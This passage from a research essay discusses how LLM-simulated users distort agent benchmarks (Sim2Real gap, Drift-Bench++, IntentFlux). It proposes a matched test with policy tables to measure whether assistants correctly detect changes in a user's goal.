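Simulated users may make asking look easier than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer in 165 customer-service tasks with 31 language models in the same role. The models were more cooperative than people, gave more information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, the models tended to change course without comment, where people would object. On an index of similarity to human behaviour, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with one another scored 92.7.

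The choice of simulator can also change the results. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent completed 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. With real users in the United States, the agent did better on some tasks and worse on others than it had with simulated users. It succeeded with 30.8% of real users on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. These figures are rough because there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

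A simulated user who answers questions too readily mainly raises the scores of assistants that ask them. This makes comparisons between assistants unfair, which would not happen if the simulator raised every score equally.

Drift-Bench++ avoids some of these problems. A program tracks what the user wants and decides what they reveal, while a language model only interprets the assistant's questions and puts the answers into words. A simulated shopper therefore can't forget their goal. But the simulated users are never undecided, and they judge every proposal correctly. Earlier experiments suggest that real users may check proposals less carefully after answering questions.

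Some of the changes are also hard to believe. In one retail conversation, a customer asks to exchange a lamp. After the assistant asks a question, the customer asks to exchange an espresso machine and a laptop from a different order instead. After another question, the customer goes back to the lamp.

On the retail tasks, the assistant that could ask succeeded 77% of the time with dependent users but 41% with "avoidant" users, who decline to answer half the questions. Zhang and colleagues describe these user types as stress tests, not estimates of how common such users are. They didn't test avoidant users with an assistant that never asks, so it is unclear whether asking is worthwhile when half the questions go unanswered.

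### A minimal matched test

A better test of how assistants handle possible changes of goal would end every version of a scenario with the same user message. In the example below, that message is "Also add a late jazz show on Saturday", and the assistant can book tickets and restaurants.

| Version | Earlier conversation | What the user now wants | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True change | Weekend with small children | An evening for the parents alone | Two tickets, no family dinner, same daytime plan |
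| Apparent change | Weekend with small children | The original family evening, because the user forgot about bedtime | Family dinner, no late tickets |
| Harmless addition | Weekend for two adults | The same weekend plus the show | Two tickets, rest of the plan unchanged |

As in the Neil Young example, the first two versions have identical text. The third has the same final message but no conflict, so an assistant that has only learned to ask about late shows will ask a needless question there.

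The designer should keep a scenario only if an assistant that makes the wrong choice would fail it. A late show that the children could happily attend would be a poor test, because the assistant could book it for everyone without working out what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues, who built IntentFlux, apply a similar rule to withdrawn requirements.

With equal numbers of each version, simple policies would get these results:

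| Policy | True change | Apparent change | Harmless addition | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silently adopt the new goal | Pass | Fail | Pass | None |
| Silently keep the old goal | Fail | Pass | Pass | None |
| Always ask | Pass | Pass | Pass | One in three conversations |
| Ask only about the conflict | Pass | Pass | Pass | None |

The table assumes that users answer correctly and that the assistant applies their answers. Both silent policies pass two thirds of the conversations and both policies that ask pass all of them, so the test has to report needless questions separately. It should also report the two silent errors separately, because unwanted tickets and a lost evening may not be equally bad.

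An assistant that states an assumption before booking should get credit if the user corrects it in time. The simulated user should therefore miss the notice about as often as a real person would. Until someone measures how often real people correct wrong assumptions, the tester could report results for different rates, such as 30%, 60% and 90%.

The tester could add a control to show whether a failure comes from missing the conflict or from misapplying the answer. In the control, the user writes, "The children are with their grandmother on Saturday night, so also add a late jazz show." If the assistant still books the family dinner, asking the user won't fix the problem. In another version, the parents could think of a babysitter only when the assistant asks. They should then state their decision in the answer, so that the assistant has a fair chance to follow it.

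The set would need many scenarios besides family trips. With 100 independent scenarios, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Narrowing that to 3 points would take about 1,000 scenarios. Before relying on a simulator, the tester should have real people play the user in some of the scenarios, with the same private information, and compare their answers with the simulator's.
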